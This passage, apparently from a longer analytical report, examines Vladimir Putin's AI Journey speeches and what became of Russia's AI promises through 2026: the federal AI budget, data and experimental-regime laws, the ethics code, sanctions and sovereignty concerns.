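Gref asked about jobs that AI would make redundant. Putin replied that every technological revolution had eliminated jobs, and that Russia did not need strikes "like the ones they had in medieval England". He was probably thinking of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, long after the Middle Ages. He wanted the country to plan how to employ and retrain people, so that "every person will be needed".

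New kinds of work did follow earlier revolutions, which supports Putin's long-run optimism, but they often came too late for workers who had lost their trade. Workers displaced by AI would need retraining, and none of the orders in the reprinted text provided it. The new AI modules were for students. Putin did not estimate how many jobs were at risk.

Afina (Athena), a virtual assistant that RT identifies as a Sber product, then asked Putin whether an AI might one day be president. He hoped not, "at any rate, not yet", according to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020). He said AI had no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, qualities he considered extremely important in people whom citizens trust with power. He also said a president sometimes had to make decisions on pensions or health care that seemed irrational because they rested on history, culture and people's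 hopes. He thought AI could still be a good helper and even a teacher for a head of state, and he expected its role in public administration to grow.

A Swiss scientist at the conference had compared AI machines to young children who gradually learn more. Putin answered that young children cannot be elected president, but that the machines would grow up and create a new environment for humankind. He suggested agreeing that the prospect of AI in power was "currently irrelevant", then said, "But we shall see."

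He was probably half joking, but the two answers give different reasons for keeping AI out of office. The first is that a president needs a conscience and a machine cannot have one, so a more capable machine would be no better qualified. The second is that the machine is still too young, which fits "not yet" better because the objection would no longer apply once the machine matured.

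## How were the speeches received, and what became of the promises?

### Reactions in Russia

Russian state media reported both speeches mostly in Putin's own words and with little criticism. TASS summarized the 2020 speech under a headline that mentioned digital medicine and a code for AI but not the draft law on data, for which Putin had set his firmest deadline. CNA lists this summary among its sources.

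Companies responded with announcements. Six of them founded the AI-Russia Alliance in 2019, and around the time of the 2020 conference Sber launched new applications and announced a non-profit organisation for AI. But their enthusiasm predated the speeches. Nocetti cites a Sberbank executive who called AI the "nuclear fuel" of Russia's future a month before the first one. Nocetti also suggests that some Russian leaders praise AI for public relations and to show loyalty to the Kremlin, so their praise is weak evidence of what they thought of the plans.

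The coverage of the 2020 conference that CNA summarises included more independent voices. Academics and industry specialists pointed to real products, including Yandex's translation software, driverless Kamaz lorries and voice assistants, but placed Russia behind the United States, China and some other countries in Europe and Asia. One of them noted that 50 to 60% of participants at global conferences were Chinese, while Russian researchers were in the minority. Attendance is a crude measure, since travel costs and visas also affect who goes, but it fits the specialists' view that Russia did too little research. Their comments were about Russian AI in general. The newspaper *Izvestia* published its article on the day Putin spoke, which left little time to consider his orders.

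In a poll that Nocetti cites, 54% of Russian respondents had a favourable attitude to AI and robots. He also reports little fear for jobs, the subject that Gref raised with Putin. In an earlier survey, only 29% thought they understood what AI was.

### Reactions abroad

TASS and RT largely relayed Putin's 2019 suggestion of moral rules to English-speaking readers. Xinhua's short 2020 report opened with digital transformation. The sharpest foreign criticism concerned Russian AI policy as a whole.

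Defense One's *Putin Urges AI Limits* responds to Putin's speech to the United Nations in September 2020, though its photograph shows him at AI Journey in 2019. In the speech, he asked the members for AI rules that would protect security, traditions, law and morality. Defense One asked whether Russia wanted such limits only for others, because Russia also opposed international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

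Russia said it was too early for such regulation because AI could not yet run a truly autonomous weapon. It did offer "meaningful human control" over future weapons as a point of agreement, and its defence ministry gave assurances that a human would always be in the loop. In August 2020 the first deputy defence minister, Ruslan Tsalikov, said that AI would help troops get information and decide faster, but would not replace them.

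This reply has some merit, because negotiators would struggle to define a weapon that nobody has built. But waiting makes a ban harder to agree, because armies that have paid for working weapons have a reason to keep them. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them on any scale. The term "meaningful human control" will also remain vague until states agree on what a person must know and decide before a weapon fires.

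Nocetti published his assessment in the same month as the second speech, but he mentions AI Journey only in passing. He calls Russia an "outsider" in AI compared with the two leaders, and blames low investment, weak links with foreign science, political pressure on private firms, dependence on foreign technology and the emigration of skilled people. But he warns against dismissing Russia, which he expects to keep niches of expertise for use in foreign policy and in governing at home.

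Nocetti also writes that the defence sector monopolises both basic research and market applications, which would mean the AI Journey speeches left out most of the subject. But "monopolises" is too strong, since Yandex and Sberbank were already selling and running AI systems. His list of weaknesses has proved more accurate, especially the dependence on foreign technology.

### The money

In early December 2020, within days of the second speech, the government approved the final federal AI project at 36.3 billion rubles (about $490 million at the time) for 2021 to 2024. This was 30% of the 120 billion that Sberbank's draft had proposed and 9% of the around 392 billion that earlier roadmaps had projected.

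CNA cites Ani Aslanyan, who runs a Telegram channel about the digital economy, as saying that the COVID crisis had left the government unable to spend large amounts on digital technology. That plausibly explains the last cut, from 120 billion to 36.3 billion. It may not explain the first, since the figure had already fallen by more than two-thirds by the time of Sberbank's draft. The comparison with 392 billion may also exaggerate the loss of public money, because Sberbank's roadmap included investment in the bank's own processes.

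The main items, with some smaller ones for comparison, were as follows.

| Purpose | Billion rubles | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI in priority industries | 10.2 | At least 50 projects by 2024 |
| Research centres | 7.3 | At least six supported each year |
| Grants to small businesses | 7.1 | At least 569 businesses by 2024 |
| Specialised AI hardware and software | 6.0 | At least three systems by 2024 |
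| Hackathons and lectures | 1.0 | At least 115 hackathons and 85 lectures by 2024 |
| Degree programmes in AI | 0.6 | 40 master's programmes by 2022 and 10 bachelor's by 2024 |
| Campaign to raise confidence in AI | 0.3 | At least 32 million people by 2024 |

If six research centres shared their money equally, each would receive about 300 million rubles ($4 million) a year, which could pay for a good university laboratory. The hardware money, about $80 million over four years, was very little for a country that wanted its processors to match foreign ones by 2024. The publicity campaign was to cost half as much as the new degree programmes.

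The federal project was only part of what Russia spent on AI. In CNA's account of the 2021 conference, Gref said AI would bring Sber 100 to 200 billion rubles in profit that year. Even the lower figure was nearly three times the project's budget for all four years. Universities and small firms depended much more on the state than Sber, which could pay for its own AI.

### Late laws and early ones

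The project was also late. Under Decree No. 490, the government had to approve it by 15 December 2019. After a meeting in June 2020, Putin set a new deadline of 31 August, according to ICT.Moscow's *Vladimir Putin instructed the government to ratify Federal project "Artificial intelligence"* (2020). A government commission attached the project document to the minutes of its meeting on 27 August, four days before the new deadline. The final version, with the reduced budget, came almost a year after the original deadline.

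Work on *experimental legal regimes* was much further along when Putin asked for laws on them in December 2020. He had already urged parliament to create them that January (Bendett, 2020, *Putin Seeks to Plug Gaps in Russia's State-Driven Tech Efforts*). A five-year regime for AI began in Moscow on 1 July, and parliament's lower house passed a national law, Federal Law No. 258-FZ, on 22 July. By October the authorities had chosen the first eight projects, including cargo drones, self-driving cars and automated hotels (CMS Law-Now, 2020, *Russia introduces regulatory sandboxes for digital innovation*).

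The national law took effect on 28 January 2021. Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* explains that parliament also had to change the laws governing each sector before the trials could begin. Putin asked for this second step, which officials were already preparing. In TASS's *Top economic official says global expertise to aid in AI rollout*, an interview from the autumn of 2020, the deputy economy minister, Oksana Tarasenko, described work on the sector rules and on a schedule of about 80 legal acts.

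The result was Federal Law No. 331-FZ, dated 2 July 2021, seven months after the speech. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The law makes provision for implementing experimental legal regimes* (2021), it allowed exemptions in medicine, communications and driverless transport. The national law also covered other areas, including finance, farming and construction. Putin had wanted the laws "quickly", and seven months is quick for legislation, but much of that speed was due to work that began before he spoke.

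*Access to data* took far longer. Under the Moscow experiment, the city and registered companies could use anonymised personal data, including health data. Gowling WLG criticised the law for not making clear who would be liable if the anonymisation failed. One bill in parliament proposed postponing the whole experiment until July 2025 because of such concerns.

Putin had wanted a draft law for the whole country by the end of March 2021. In November 2021 he again asked for clear rules on anonymised data and for access to state databases, and warned that a data monopoly would limit competition. Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects* reports that in January 2023 he ordered the AI Alliance to propose how developers could get such data.

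Putin signed Federal Law No. 233-FZ on 8 August 2024, three years and eight months after the 2020 speech, and its main provisions took effect in September 2025. It allows the digital ministry to require companies to put anonymised data into a state system, where approved users can work with it. Small developers may benefit from data that large companies would never have shared. But the state decides who gets access, and a single store of data about millions of people is an attractive target for thieves.

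The *research centres* came sooner. The government selected six in 2021, so it met the target for their number in the first year, but that number doesn't measure the quality of their work.

*Moral rules* came in two stages after the 2019 speech. On 19 August 2020 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics. According to Defense One, it gives priority to human well-being and safety, and forbids AI systems to harm people on their own initiative. The government had therefore already set out some principles when Putin renewed his call for a code that December.

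Members of the AI Alliance and other organisations signed a Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2021, almost two years after Putin's suggestion. The code is voluntary. It applies only to civilian systems, so it does not address Defense One's criticism, which was about weapons.

The results of the requests about industry, tax incentives and teaching are harder to trace because Putin attached few measures to them. At AI Journey on 12 November 2021, he himself said that government help for businesses adopting new technology, including tax incentives, was moving unacceptably slowly. He wanted companies to move from "isolated experiments" to complete projects, and he again asked for AI training suited to specialists in each sector.

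### After the invasion of Ukraine

In late 2021, three months before it invaded Ukraine, Russia still had some grounds for optimism. New machines from Yandex and Sber had raised its position in the world supercomputer rankings, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko forecast that by 2030 the country would be fourth in the world by volume of scientific research.

The sanctions that followed hit the weakest part of the strategy, its dependence on foreign hardware. The world's main chip producers stopped exporting to Russia, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In 2019 Sberbank could buy Nvidia's chips for its supercomputer, but a successor machine would now have to rely on existing stock, intermediaries or slower parts.

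Russia also lost people to emigration, which had already been a problem before the war. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year. Many continued to work remotely for Russian employers, so companies lost fewer workers than that. Still, the strategy had aimed for the opposite, proposing better pay and conditions to bring Russians home.

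Yandex, which Putin had praised in 2020, suffered too. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that by late 2023 its Dutch parent company was selling its Russian business after clashes with the censors. GZERO also cites a Stanford University count of significant machine-learning systems, with 16 from the United States, eight from Britain, three from China and one from Russia.

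At AI Journey in November 2023, Putin called the dominance of foreign AI "unacceptable and dangerous" and promised a more ambitious strategy, with more supercomputers, more education and a special focus on generative AI. In January 2024 he told the government to provide for large generative models in key industries, according to TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*. He signed the revised strategy in February. Under the three-year cycle set in 2019, a revision had been due in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

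Putin also looked for partners outside the West. At the December 2024 conference he announced cooperation on AI with other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Three weeks later the Kremlin published his order to the government and Sberbank to develop cooperation with China. This could help with research and equipment, but Russia would still depend on foreign suppliers, though it may consider Chinese suppliers less likely than Western ones to cut it off.

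### Where things stand now

On 19 November 2025, Putin told AI Journey that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. In 2019 he had talked mainly about economic strength and the country's place in the world, but he now argued that language models could shape how entire countries think. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reports that Putin wanted only Russian models used for national security and intelligence, so that data would not leave the country.

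He also ordered a central headquarters to direct the AI industry. The digital ministry already had an analytical centre, but it lacked the administrative power to do this, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). Six years after the first speech, Putin still needed a body that could make ministries and companies carry out the plans. He also asked for a national implementation plan and set a goal for AI to add more than 11 trillion rubles to the economy by 2030.

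The next conference opened in Moscow on 26 November 2026. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* ("Putin spoke at the plenary session of AI Journey in Moscow", 2026) reports that Tokayev attended again. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* ("Putin proposed updating Russia's AI strategy to 2036"), reports that Putin proposed an updated strategy running to 2036, six years beyond the original, and asked for approval of a national action plan. The request suggests that the government had not settled the plan he asked for a year earlier.

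Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports Putin's warning that Russia must not let itself be put in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. This is a practical concern now that Russia has lost chip imports. He proposed independent infrastructure, Russia's own safety and quality requirements for its largest models, and large and small nuclear power stations to supply AI with electricity. He admitted that the most advanced models were becoming more expensive, and warned that banks lending to such projects might not get their money back.

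Putin also said that a model trained on foreign values passes them on "imperceptibly" to millions of people. Kommersant reports that he called on scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for Russian models, and presented this as a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking". The worry has a basis, since training data does affect the views a model expresses. But it applies equally to a model trained on values the Russian state has chosen, and Russians would be less likely to notice the influence if they had no other model to compare it with.

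Putin described Russian AI researchers as among the most cited in the world, but Russia does less well on broader measures. The British company Tortoise Media ranked it 31st of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index, behind India and Brazil as well as the leaders. Unlike many richer countries, Russia has its own language models, Sber's GigaChat and YandexGPT. But in Bryanski's assessment, it still lags behind the United States and China, and sanctions on chips make it harder to get the computing power it would need to catch up.
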